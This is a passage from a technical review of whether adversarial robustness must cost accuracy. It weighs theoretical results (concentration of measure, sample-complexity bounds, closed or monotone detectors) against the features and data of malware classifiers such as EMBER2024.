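The one-feature example behind the rates n^(−3/8) and n^(−1/3) has α = 1/2, β₋ = 1 and r = n^(−1/2), so r is 0.001 with a million examples. Ignoring constants, a learner with the best clean rate must keep pockets as narrow as about 0.01. The least favourable distribution has about ten of them, and each adds 0.001 to the robust risk, for a total of 0.01. A learner with the best robust rate erases every pocket narrower than about 0.03. This reduces its worst excess robust risk to about 0.0056, but raises its worst excess clean risk from about 0.001 to 0.0056.

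The loss in this example is real but below half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 400 examples, in which they chose among classifiers by robust error on held-out data. This increased excess clean risk only modestly compared with choosing by clean error, even at larger attack radii.

For malware, the number of features matters more than these constants. If every exponent is 1, the radii in the corollary must be well above n^(−2/(d+2)). With a million examples, this threshold is 0.0001 for one feature and about 0.99 for the 2,568 features of EMBER2024. Lowering the EMBER2024 threshold to 0.1 would take around 10^1285 examples. The corollary requires a radius far above the threshold and far below 1, so it does not apply to a detector of this size trained on any possible collection of programs. Real features may vary in far fewer dimensions, but then their density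 would not be positive throughout the cube.

The theorem also concerns the worst case over a broad class of distributions. Malware may not have pockets of the harmful widths, so a learner that fails the guarantee could still do well on malware.

### When no accurate predictor is smooth

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, makes far weaker assumptions about the data. The main claim is that robustness costs accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth. For classification, smoothness means that small changes to an input rarely change the verdict, so that B(f) is small. Bahmani proves that

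R(f) + R_A(f) ≥ max { B(f), P(Y ≠ Y′) }

where Y and Y′ are two labels drawn independently for the same input. Suppose every classifier with nearly the best clean risk has a B(f) far above that risk. A classifier whose robust risk was close to the best clean risk would also have a low clean risk, since robust risk is never the smaller of the two. It would then be one of the nearly optimal classifiers, and its two risks would have to add up to at least B(f), which is impossible.

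For plain misclassification, this inequality adds little to the result of Zhang and colleagues. An attacker who can alter both classes causes an error on every input whose verdict can change, so the robust risk alone is at least B(f). Bahmani mainly extends the argument to other ways of scoring predictions, including the squared error used in regression. In linear regression with d uncorrelated features of equal variance and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, robustness becomes impossible when the attacker can shift every feature by much more than 1/√d standard deviations, which is about 0.02 for 2,568 features, ignoring constants.

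The inequality does not prove a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because a single classifier can still have the best of both. In the earlier case with removable marks, any classifier with no clean errors must flag the five programs in 100 whose mark the attacker can remove, and pass the legitimate programs they resemble once the mark is gone. So B(f) is at least 5 percent, and no perfectly accurate classifier is smooth. A classifier whose verdicts never change under attack must give up five points of clean accuracy. Yet the rule that flags every marked program has both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy. Bahmani's condition implies that keeping verdicts stable lowers accuracy, but a classifier can have the best robust accuracy without stable verdicts.

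Bahmani also derives a necessary condition for avoiding the cost. It uses a quantity that resembles the Poincaré constant, which in analysis relates how much a function varies overall to how steeply it changes locally. For a two-class detector, take the share of programs that receive the less common verdict and divide it by B(f). The constant K is the highest value of this ratio over all the classifiers under consideration. If the classes are equally common, and some classifier has a clean and robust risk of at most 1 percent, the theorem requires

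0.01 + (K + 1) × 0.01 ≥ 0.5

so K must be at least 48. Some classifier must therefore divide the programs into two large groups with few programs near the border. This is easy to satisfy for malware, because the classifier that does so need not be any good at detecting it. Sorting programs by a property that attackers cannot alter makes K infinite, even if the property has nothing to do with malware. Meeting the condition is thus no evidence that a detector can avoid the cost.

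*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same spread. The classifier is a simplified version of the neural networks used in language models. Given enough layers, unlimited data and an attacker too weak to cancel the difference in means, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy exactly when the attacker has some power and the difference between the means involves directions with at least two levels of noise. With a single noise level there is no loss, which agrees with Bhagoji and colleagues' finding that the trade-off depends on how the attacker's limit compares with the spread of the data.

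### Concentration of measure

Another approach is to study how far other inputs are from the ones a classifier already gets wrong. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, any set containing half of the probability is close to almost every point.

Let κ(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of the probability. If a classifier's error rate is above κ(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Suppose instead that at least half lay farther than b from every error. By definition, at most a share κ(b) of inputs would be farther than b from that half. Since the error rate is above κ(b), at least one error would be within b of that half, which is a contradiction. Applying the definition again,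 to the inputs within b of an error, shows that all but at most a share κ(b) of inputs lie within 2b of an error, which is nearly all of them when κ(b) is small.

If an input consists of n independent features, and distance is the number of features changed, a known inequality gives the result in one step. For any set of inputs S, the share of inputs within b changes of S is at least

1 − e^(−b²/n) / P(S)

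If inputs consist of 10,000 independent fair bits and a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, then at least 99 percent of inputs lie within b bit flips of an error whenever e^(−b²/10,000) / 0.01 ≤ 0.01. Solving for b gives √(10,000 × ln 10,000) ≈ 303.5, and because the number of flips must be whole, 303 are enough. For any classifier with this error rate, an attacker who can flip about 3 percent of the bits can therefore reach an error from 99 percent of inputs.

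*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) obtains the same figure from a different formula, and a lower figure of about 234 by direct calculation. Errors are hardest to reach when they are packed tightly together, for example when they are all the inputs with unusually few 1s. The number of 1s averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so about 1 percent of inputs have 4,883 or fewer, and 99 percent have 5,116 or fewer. Getting from 5,116 to 4,883 takes 233 flips.

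*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) proves a related result for certain problems on the sphere and the cube. These proofs show that a nearby error exists. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that, when features are independent, an attacker can also find such an error in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

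### Vulnerability without a trade-off

The concentration theorem applies only to classifiers with some initial error, and its guarantee weakens as that error falls. If the classifier is wrong on 0.01 percent of inputs instead of 1 percent, the formula of Diochnos and colleagues gives 366 flips instead of 303. Cutting the error a hundredfold therefore makes the guaranteed attack slightly harder, whereas a trade-off would require some gain in accuracy to reduce robustness.

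The setting rules out a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Mahloujifar and colleagues assume that a fixed rule c gives every input its true label, and they count an attack as successful only if the classifier gets the altered input's own true label wrong. A classifier equal to c makes no errors, so no attack on it can succeed, and it has the best possible clean and robust accuracy. In experiments by Diochnos and colleagues with simple logical rules, the distance to an error under this definition was infinite whenever the learning algorithm found the true rule.

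This definition also fits malware poorly. A malware author wants a program to stay malicious but pass as legitimate. Flipping 303 arbitrary bits may instead produce a harmless program that the detector wrongly flags. If all of a detector's errors are false alarms, the theorem still implies that 99 percent of inputs are within 303 flips of an error, but no malware escapes detection. The definition based on the original program's label avoids this problem, as long as the permitted changes keep malware malicious.

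Critics have also questioned whether the argument applies to natural data. Concentration proofs rely on most points in a high-dimensional region lying near its edge. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that if real data lie near the centre instead, the proofs do not explain why attackers can fool classifiers with small changes. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that existing bounds do not cover the distributions behind images, voices or other practical data.

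### Applying the assumptions to programs

Many malware features are discrete. The Drebin features for Android apps form a vector of up to 1,461,078 yes-or-no entries, according to *DeepTrust* (2025). These vectors lie only at the corners of a cube, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume a positive density throughout the cube. Neighboring corners are a distance of 1 apart, so an attacker who can move less than that cannot produce any other valid vector. An attacker who can move farther may be able to reverse several features, which is no longer a small perturbation.

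Concentration of measure applies to yes-or-no features, but the version for independent features does not account for dependence between them. Suppose the 10,000 bits consist of 100 independent groups, each containing 100 identical copies. The inequality then guarantees an error within 30 group changes, which is 3,000 bits, or 30 percent of the input instead of 3 percent. If all 10,000 bits are copies of one another, it guarantees nothing useful. But counting bits may understate what an attacker can do, because if one edit to a program changes a whole group, the attacker needs only 30 edits.

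For this reason, a bound for malware should count the edits an attacker can make, not only the features that change. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) is a step toward such a bound. Its detector sorts features into groups, keeps a fixed percentage of the groups, sets the rest to zero, and certifies its verdicts by majority vote. The groups may still not match the sets of features that real edits change together.

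If an attacker can change bits in only one direction, robustness depends on where the errors lie as well as on how common they are. The earlier classifier is wrong only about inputs with 4,883 or fewer ones, so an attacker who can only turn zeros into ones cannot turn a correctly classified input into an error, however many bits they change. If the errors were instead among inputs with unusually many ones, the attacker could reach them easily. Real programs fall between one-way and two-way changes, since additions are generally easier than removals but can still lower some feature values.

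Finally, because some altered vectors belong to no working program, the benchmark that *DeepTrust* used tests altered vectors and altered apps separately.

Bahmani uses distances only to simplify the presentation and expects the argument to adapt easily to other limits on the attacker. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work how more general changes would affect their rates. The basic inequalities still hold for programs if they count only malware that can escape detection. The rates and the concentration bounds do not carry over directly, because they depend on the shape of the space in which the attacker moves.

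## The case that limited data, models and training cause the loss

Some researchers think a classifier that is both accurate and robust often exists, and they blame the lost accuracy on current methods for failing to find it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that image researchers usually allow only changes that people cannot see. People can therefore classify the altered images both accurately and robustly, so a trade-off in a trained network must come from something other than the task.

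According to *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019), robust classification may need more training data, more computation or a more complex classifier than ordinary classification does. Several papers construct examples in which too little data or too simple a model causes the whole loss, even though a robust and accurate classifier exists.

### Classes that lie far apart

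Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call two classes r-separated if every possible input of one is at least 2r away from every possible input of the other. They prove that some classifier then makes no errors, even if an attacker can move any input by up to r. Let D₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of the positive class, and D₋(x) the distance to the nearest input of the negative class. The classifier uses the sign of

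f(x) = [D₋(x) − D₊(x)] / 2r

so it picks the nearer class. For a positive input, D₊ is zero and D₋ is at least 2r, which makes f at least 1. Moving the input a distance t raises D₊ by at most t and lowers D₋ by at most t, so f falls by at most t/r. The sign cannot change while t is less than r. The same argument works for negative inputs.

Yang and colleagues then measured the separation in four image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

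| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

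After setting aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in SVHN, Yang and colleagues find that images from different classes are always more than twice the attack size apart. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to these tasks. The distribution in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this separation condition, because its normal distributions overlap and its attacker can shift each weak feature by the full distance between the class means.

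These measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. In a set of 50,000 random-noise images with 3,072 pixel values each, as in CIFAR-10, even the two most similar images would differ by about 0.9 in some pixel. The set would pass the separation test even with random labels, although no learner could predict the labels of new images. Distances between existing images also do not rule out an attacker creating a new image that really looks like another class. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a scaling study that estimates robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90 percent, partly because some altered images fool people too.

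### Models that are too simple

In Nakkiran's first example, the label is +1 or −1, and each of n features independently matches it with probability 0.51. The attacker can shift every feature by one half. With 40,000 features, the sign of their sum gives the right label more than 99.99 percent of the time. The sum typically has the label's sign and a size of about 800, but the attacker can shift it by 20,000 and so reverse its sign. Rounding each feature back to +1 or −1 before adding removes the attack, because a shift of one half cannot change a feature's sign, so robust accuracy is also above 99.99 percent.

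A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted features, cannot do this rounding. Within that family there is a trade-off. A rule that uses one feature is right 51 percent of the time, with or without an attack. Adding up three features raises clean accuracy to 51.5 percent, but the attacker can now shift the sum by 1.5, which overturns every correct verdict except those where all three features are right. Robust accuracy drops to 13 percent. For linear rules that give each feature a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

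robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a positive constant that does not depend on the number of features. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100 percent.

In a second example, a robust classifier has to do much more than round. One feature determines the label, but its signal is so faint that the attacker can erase it. The other features also determine the label, but through a function so complicated that no algorithm running in less than exponential time can predict its output noticeably better than guessing. A rule that reads the faint feature makes no errors on unaltered data. A robust classifier exists, but it has to compute the complicated function, which takes exponential time. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests a milder version in which the function is too hard only for neural networks of a certain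 size. A larger network could then avoid the trade-off.

Rounding would not protect a malware classifier in this way, because a malware author who adds an imported function changes the corresponding entry all the way from 0 to 1.

### Too little data

A learner with the right kind of model can still lack data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes with normally distributed features and opposite means, θ and −θ. Each of the d features has a mean of about 1 in size and noise with a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). The learner reverses the sign of the examples from the negative class, averages all n examples, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

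With a suitable constant in σ, one example is enough for a clean error of at most 1 percent. Each weight is then mostly noise, but the errors largely cancel when the rule adds up many features. The attacker can stop them from cancelling. By shifting each feature by ε against its weight, the attacker lowers the score by about ε·d·σ, or ε·d^(5/4), while the true signal contributes only about d. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The signal therefore outweighs the attack once n reaches the order of

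ε²σ² ≈ ε²√d

Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, which is no better than guessing. With enough examples, the simple averaging rule has a robust error of at most 1 percent for attacks up to a fixed size, so too little data accounts for the whole loss in this case.

EMBER2024 has 2,568 features, so √d is about 51. If malware followed this model, the dataset's 3.2 million files would be ample, and a shortage of data could not explain a lasting loss of accuracy. But the model assumes independent, bell-shaped noise of equal size in every feature, and program features behave very differently.

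The amount of data needed also depends on the model. In a second distribution, with features that are always +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues show that linear rules again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy, while a rule that first rounds the features needs no more.

More data can also make the loss bigger before it gets smaller. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves this for normally distributed and two-valued features. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also studies how training set size affects clean accuracy. According to Raghunathan and colleagues' summary of related results by Min and colleagues, the gap first grows and then vanishes with unlimited data if the attacker is weak, but remains if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer. Tsipras and colleagues found in digit experiments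 that adversarial training helped with few examples and hurt with many. Their finding therefore does not rule out a shortage of data as the cause.

### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when every altered example has the correct label and a perfect robust rule exists. Raghunathan and colleagues give a small example in regression, where the learner predicts a number. The correct answer is always x₁ + x₃, and the feature x₂ is irrelevant. The learner sees one example, (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. Many rules fit it, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest weights, which are also (0, 0, 1).

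Training then adds the altered example (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit both examples, (½, ½, 1), and so wrongly gives x₂ half the weight that belongs to x₁. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, with average squares of 1 and 10, the mean squared error on ordinary inputs rises from 1 to 2.75. The perfect rule, (1, 0, 1), also fits both examples, and the learner would find it if its examples covered all three directions. In experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy by less as the training set grew.

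Raghunathan and colleagues reduce the loss of accuracy with robust self-training. They train an ordinary classifier, use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then train a second classifier on both the original and the newly labelled data. The second classifier's training penalises predictions that differ from the labels or change when an attacker alters the inputs. They prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the second predictor has no more clean error than the first, and its robust error equals its clean error. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains why unlabelled data can help. It splits robust risk into a part that measures accuracy, which needs labels, and a part that measures whether predictions stay stable under attack, which does not.

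On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.2 percent clean accuracy and 0.8 percent robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 87.3 and 45.8 percent. Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised the adversarial training figures to 91.8 and 58.5 percent, recovering more than half of the lost clean accuracy. However, an ordinary classifier that used the same unlabelled images reached 96.4 percent clean accuracy, 4.6 points higher. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the images, training against those changes raised clean accuracy from 94.6 to 95.0 percent and robust accuracy from 0.2 to 73.9 percent.

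Yang and colleagues also found signs of poor training. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on about 93 percent of its training images but only 44 percent of new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved one robust training method on SVHN. Clean accuracy rose from 91.9 to 94.1 percent and robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 percent. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7 percent.

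### Learning under any set of permitted changes

These examples mostly assume small shifts in numerical features. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves a result for any set of permitted changes, which would include function-preserving changes to programs. The result uses the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, the largest number of inputs that members of the family can label in every possible way. For linear rules with an adjustable threshold, this is one more than the number of features. Given enough examples, a learner can get close to the family's best clean accuracy exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The paper proves that a finite VC dimension is also enough to get close to the family's best robust accuracy.

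The learner may have to choose a classifier outside the family, though. In some families with a VC dimension of at most 1, every member is vulnerable on some inputs, and a learner cannot tell from a sample which of those inputs will turn up later. For any sample size there is such a family in which one member has no robust error, yet any learner that picks a member has a robust error above one eighth with a probability of at least one seventh. A learner can avoid this by training many members on small subsets of the data and combining them by majority vote into a classifier that need not belong to the family. The members are vulnerable in different places, so most of them can still classify each altered input correctly.

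The number of examples needed to guarantee low robust error can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. For linear rules, it grows roughly with the square of that dimension. If some linear rule on 2,568 features had no robust error, guaranteeing that a learner finds a rule with robust error below 1 percent would take about 660 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about 200 times as many as EMBER2024 contains, although a learner might succeed with far fewer.

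The theorem also does not show that a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. It compares the learner with the classifier in the family that has the highest robust accuracy, and another classifier in the family may have higher clean accuracy. In the earlier two-feature example, the learner would learn the rule that uses only the unalterable feature and lose the same five points of accuracy.

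### How far the robust boundary can move

Morris and colleagues study how large the loss is when the learner can use any classifier. They limit the distance between the robust and Bayes boundaries to order √ε or ε by weighing the gains and losses of a small correction. Suppose the robust classifier flags a region that extends a distance D beyond the Bayes boundary, where legitimate inputs are more common than malicious ones. Passing some of these inputs instead would prevent false alarms on legitimate inputs within a ball of radius r, but could let malicious inputs within a radius of up to r + 2ε evade detection.

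The benefit grows with D, because legitimate inputs become relatively more common farther from the boundary. The drawback comes from the larger ball, whose volume exceeds that of the smaller one by a fraction of about 2εd/r, where d is the number of features. If r is about half of D, the benefit outweighs the drawback whenever D² is well above εd. The best robust classifier cannot be improved this way, so its D is at most of order √(εd). If the Bayes boundary is smooth, the ball need not shrink with D, and the limit improves to order εd.

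Here, a small distance D between the boundaries leads to a small loss of clean accuracy. Near the Bayes boundary, the densities of the two classes differ by an amount proportional to the distance from it, so the accuracy lost within a bounded region is of order D². For a fixed number of features, the loss is of order ε for a rough boundary and ε² for a smooth one. It need not be zero, but it shrinks quickly as the attacker gets weaker.

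Morris and colleagues' result is compatible with the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues prove for narrow pockets. Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let the attack radius ε shrink, so any pocket eventually becomes wide compared with ε. Zhang and colleagues choose the worst distribution for each ε, and that distribution can always contain pockets of the most harmful width.

The theorem helps little with malware. It assumes continuous densities, so it does not cover discrete features, and neither do the rates of Zhang and colleagues. Its finite-data version needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of features and C is between 3/2 and 3. With ε = 0.1, C = 1.5 and the 2,381 features of an earlier EMBER feature set, that is about 10^3571 examples.

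### Image classifiers in 2026

If current methods cause the loss, better methods should reduce it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers from the public ranking RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the most robust model for each task. The last column gives the average loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for all robust models for the task compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

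| Task and largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones. The best ordinary models often have different designs and more training data, so the last column better isolates the accuracy lost to robustness. It is still approximate because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the comparisons. The newest robust models in the ranking date from 2024.

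Both kinds of accuracy have improved. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Raghunathan and colleagues had 87.3 percent clean and 45.8 percent robust accuracy at the same attack size, under a weaker test. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6 percent for models published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those published in 2024. Design and training also greatly affect robust accuracy among models with similar clean accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested 17 robust ImageNet models on 1,000 images. One had 75.3 percent clean and 38.8 percent robust accuracy, while another had 75.0 percent clean and 53.6 percent robust accuracy.

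Part of the earlier loss was therefore avoidable. Further progress could shrink the rest, or some of it could be permanent, and we cannot tell which from these figures.

### From images to programs

The main objection to applying this work to malware is that image researchers limit the attacker to small changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes "cover only a small portion of the space of possible attacks". If a malware author adds a lot of benign-looking content, the altered program may be farther from the original than the original was from the nearest legitimate program. In that case, a gap between the classes doesn't protect the classifier, even if the gap is large compared with the changes that image researchers allow.

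The idea behind the separation theorem still holds if reachability replaces distance. A classifier that flags exactly the feature vectors an attacker can produce from malware makes no errors, with or without an attack, if no malicious program can be paired with a legitimate one in the earlier matching argument. Only evidence from programs can settle whether real malware meets this condition.

The argument from human vision is also weaker for malware. An analyst who studies the code may still recognise heavily disguised malware, which suggests that the whole program contains enough evidence for a robust and accurate verdict. But a static classifier uses only the features extracted from the program, which may leave out the evidence the analyst relies on.

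## The case for judging robustness by what an attacker can change

Gimenez and colleagues reject limits on the size of a change because nobody looks at a program's bytes before running it. An attacker can double a program's size, as long as it still works. On this view, whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends on which programs an attacker can produce, however much they differ from the original.

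### Which changes count

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic change. One of them, that the program keep its function, is especially hard to check because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike. They therefore count an altered program as equivalent to the original if both behave the same way on every test in a chosen suite, though it may still be broken in a way the tests miss. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reviews earlier studies of attacks on Android detectors, finds that none of them tested function reliably, and concludes that they overestimated how often attacks succeed.

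Defenders can also affect the condition that a change must survive routine cleaning. An attacker can add unused permissions to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists what the app may do, without breaking the app. But this change won't survive if the defender removes unused permissions. The set A(z) of programs that an attacker can turn z into therefore depends partly on what the defender does before classification.

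Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on feature vectors is sure to work on real programs if, for every permitted change to the vector, the attacker knows a transformation of the program that produces exactly that change. Images usually meet this requirement because an attacker can set each pixel separately. Side-effect features generally prevent programs from meeting it, although it may hold for some of their features.

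### An ordering of programs

Gimenez and colleagues replace distance with an ordering. Let M be the list of transformations available to the attacker, and write P ≼ P′ if some sequence of transformations in M turns P into P′. Every program is related to itself, because the attacker may do nothing. The relation is also transitive, so if P ≼ P′ and P′ ≼ P″, then P ≼ P″. Two programs may be unrelated, or the attacker may be able to turn each into the other.

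A distance limit differs from what an attacker can change in two ways. Distance is the same in both directions, whereas adding a section to a program may be easy and removing one hard. An attacker can also make one change after another, but a limit of r can allow two changes separately and forbid them together, because two moves of length r can add up to a move of 2r.

With φ for the features, f for the score and τ for the threshold, Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if, for all programs with P ≼ P′,

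f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

A robust detector is thus a closed rule, meaning that if it flags a program, it still flags it after any permitted changes. *Phantomware* (2026), a framework for generating training data, makes the same point about a single malicious program. If the detector flags every variant that keeps the program's function, no attack can produce a working variant that evades the detector.

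Robustness in this sense does not require accuracy. A detector that flags everything is robust, and so is one that flags nothing.

### Building and rewriting robust detectors

Proposition 1 gives a way to build a robust detector from features whose values no transformation in M can lower and a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature value rises. If P ≼ P′, every feature value is at least as high in P′ as in P, so the score of P′ is at least as high too. A program above the threshold therefore stays above it, however much the attacker adds.

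Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand for this purpose. They include the number of sections, the number of statically imported functions, and signs of an altered DOS stub or a removed digital signature. The choice assumes that the attacker lacks the malware's source code and so cannot easily lower the number of imported functions.

Proposition 2 states the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier applied to reprocessed features. The proof ranks feature vectors by the detector's score. A function g turns each vector into new values that respect this ranking, and a function h turns those values back into some vector with the same score. The rewritten detector gives every program its original score, and the part after g is monotone by construction.

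This rewriting works for any detector, even one that is easy to evade, because g can be the score itself. Robustness has to come from a further property, that permitted changes never lower the output of g. The proof asserts that robust detectors have this property, but the definition of robustness requires only that the verdict stay the same. If the threshold is 0.5, a permitted change can lower a program's score from 0.9 to 0.7 without violating the definition. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) draw this distinction in *More Is Never Less*. Their detector's score never falls when an attacker adds features, but they note that robustness requires only an unchanged malicious verdict.

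The gap in the proof is easy to close by letting g be the detector's verdict, 1 for flagged and 0 for passed. No permitted change can turn a robust detector's 1 into a 0, so the verdict is itself a feature that attackers cannot lower. A classifier that takes only this feature as input and outputs it unchanged is monotone.

The proposition does not establish how accurate the best robust detector is. It turns any robust detector into a monotone one that gives the same verdicts, including the mistakes. If the original detector flags everything, so does the monotone one. Gimenez and colleagues claim only that if an accurate robust detector exists, a monotone one can match it.

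### Interchangeable system calls

Some features are safe only in combination. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, the attacker can replace the system call CreateFile with an equivalent one, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers one call's count by 1 and raises the other's by 1, so a monotone classifier cannot safely use either count alone, but it can use their sum, which stays the same.

Suppose a detector combines the counts into a new feature,

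a × (number of CreateFile calls) + b × (number of CreateFileEx calls)

Replacing the first call (weight a) with the second (weight b) changes this feature by b − a, and the reverse changes it by a − b. If the attacker can make both replacements, the feature is safe only when a = b. If only the first is possible, b must be at least a. The attacker can also add calls that do nothing, so neither weight can be negative.

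Gimenez and colleagues' framework, ERDALT, learns such combinations. Its first layer, L, is linear and has no constant term, and a monotone classifier follows it. Proposition 3 assumes that the transformations can change the feature vector in only finitely many ways, whatever program they start from, and that the designer knows all of these changes during training. The detector is robust if L turns none of them into a vector with a negative entry. When n transformations change the features by δ₁, …, δₙ in turn,

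L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

so the inputs to the monotone classifier cannot fall, and neither can its score.

Features that record proportions violate the first assumption. Adding 1,000 bytes of text shifts the byte frequencies of a small file more than those of a large one, so the same transformation affects different files differently. The second assumption is also hard to meet. In practice, ERDALT learns the possible changes from examples of attacks, so Gimenez and colleagues describe it as empirically rather than certifiably robust.

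### When robustness must reduce accuracy

The three propositions don't establish how much accuracy a closed rule loses. When attackers alter only malware, a short argument is enough to determine this. The argument assumes that any sequence of permitted changes is itself permitted, and that an attacker can make the same changes to programs the classifier cannot tell apart.

Let F be the set of programs that some classifier flags. Define its core as the programs whose every reachable version is in F:

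F° = { z : every program in A(z) is in F }

We can replace the classifier with one that flags only the core, and this new rule is closed. If z is in the core and the attacker turns it into z′, anything reachable from z′ is also reachable from z, so it lies in F. Therefore z′ is also in the core.

The new rule also catches the same malware under attack as the original classifier. The original catches a malicious program in the worst case only if all the program's reachable versions are in F, which is the condition for belonging to the core. Because the core is part of F, the new rule raises no more false alarms than the original.

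Every classifier therefore has a closed rule that is at least as good under attack. A closed rule has the same robust accuracy as clean accuracy, because the malware it flags stays flagged and nobody alters the legitimate programs. It follows that

best robust accuracy = best clean accuracy among closed rules

If a Bayes-optimal rule is closed, it has the best clean and robust accuracy, so there is no trade-off. (There may be several Bayes-optimal rules, since either verdict is optimal for a program that is equally likely to be malicious or legitimate.) If none is closed, the best robust accuracy is lower than the best clean accuracy. This gap usually comes with a trade-off, but not in the earlier case with removable marks. The Bayes rule there is not closed, because it passes five malicious programs once the attacker removes their marks, but it still has the best clean and robust accuracy.

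The exception arises because flagging those five programs causes no false alarms. For any classifier,

R_A(F) = R_A(F°) + P[ z is legitimate, and in F but not in F° ]

Flagging combinations of features outside the core catches no malware in the worst case, and it reduces robust accuracy only when legitimate software has those combinations. A designer can therefore take a closed rule and also flag every combination that occurs only in malware, without losing either kind of accuracy. There is no trade-off exactly when some closed rule with the best clean accuracy among closed rules becomes Bayes-optimal after these additions. If every combination found in malware also occurs in some legitimate software, there is nothing to add, so a trade-off exists exactly when no Bayes-optimal rule is closed.

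The simpler condition applies to the first two-feature example. The attacker can add g, so a closed rule that flags programs with neither feature must also flag those with only g. The Bayes rule flags programs with neither feature but passes those with only g, so it is not closed and there is a trade-off. Of the nine possible closed rules, the most accurate is the rule that scored 85 percent, which flags programs with s and passes the rest. In the version with a more reliable s, the Bayes rule uses only s. The attacker cannot change s, so this rule is closed and there is no trade-off.

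### A parallel result about test scores

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result about college applicants who can hide a bad test score. The college cannot distinguish a hidden score from a test the applicant never took. A rule is "truthful" if no applicant gains by hiding anything, which corresponds to a closed rule for malware. Because an applicant who has hidden one score can still hide another, any rule can be converted into an equivalent truthful one.

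In their problem, qualified applicants also hide scores. The malware equivalent would be legitimate developers altering their software to avoid false alarms. If these developers could make the same changes as attackers, the best accuracy under alteration would stay the same, because nobody gains from altering a program under a closed rule.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues also show how to find the best rule when the distribution is known. Applied to malware, their method divides the combinations of features into flagged and passed. Passing a combination adds its share of malware to the total loss, and flagging it adds its share of legitimate software. An infinite penalty prevents the method from flagging one combination while passing another that the attacker can reach from it. The division with the smallest total loss is called a minimum cut.

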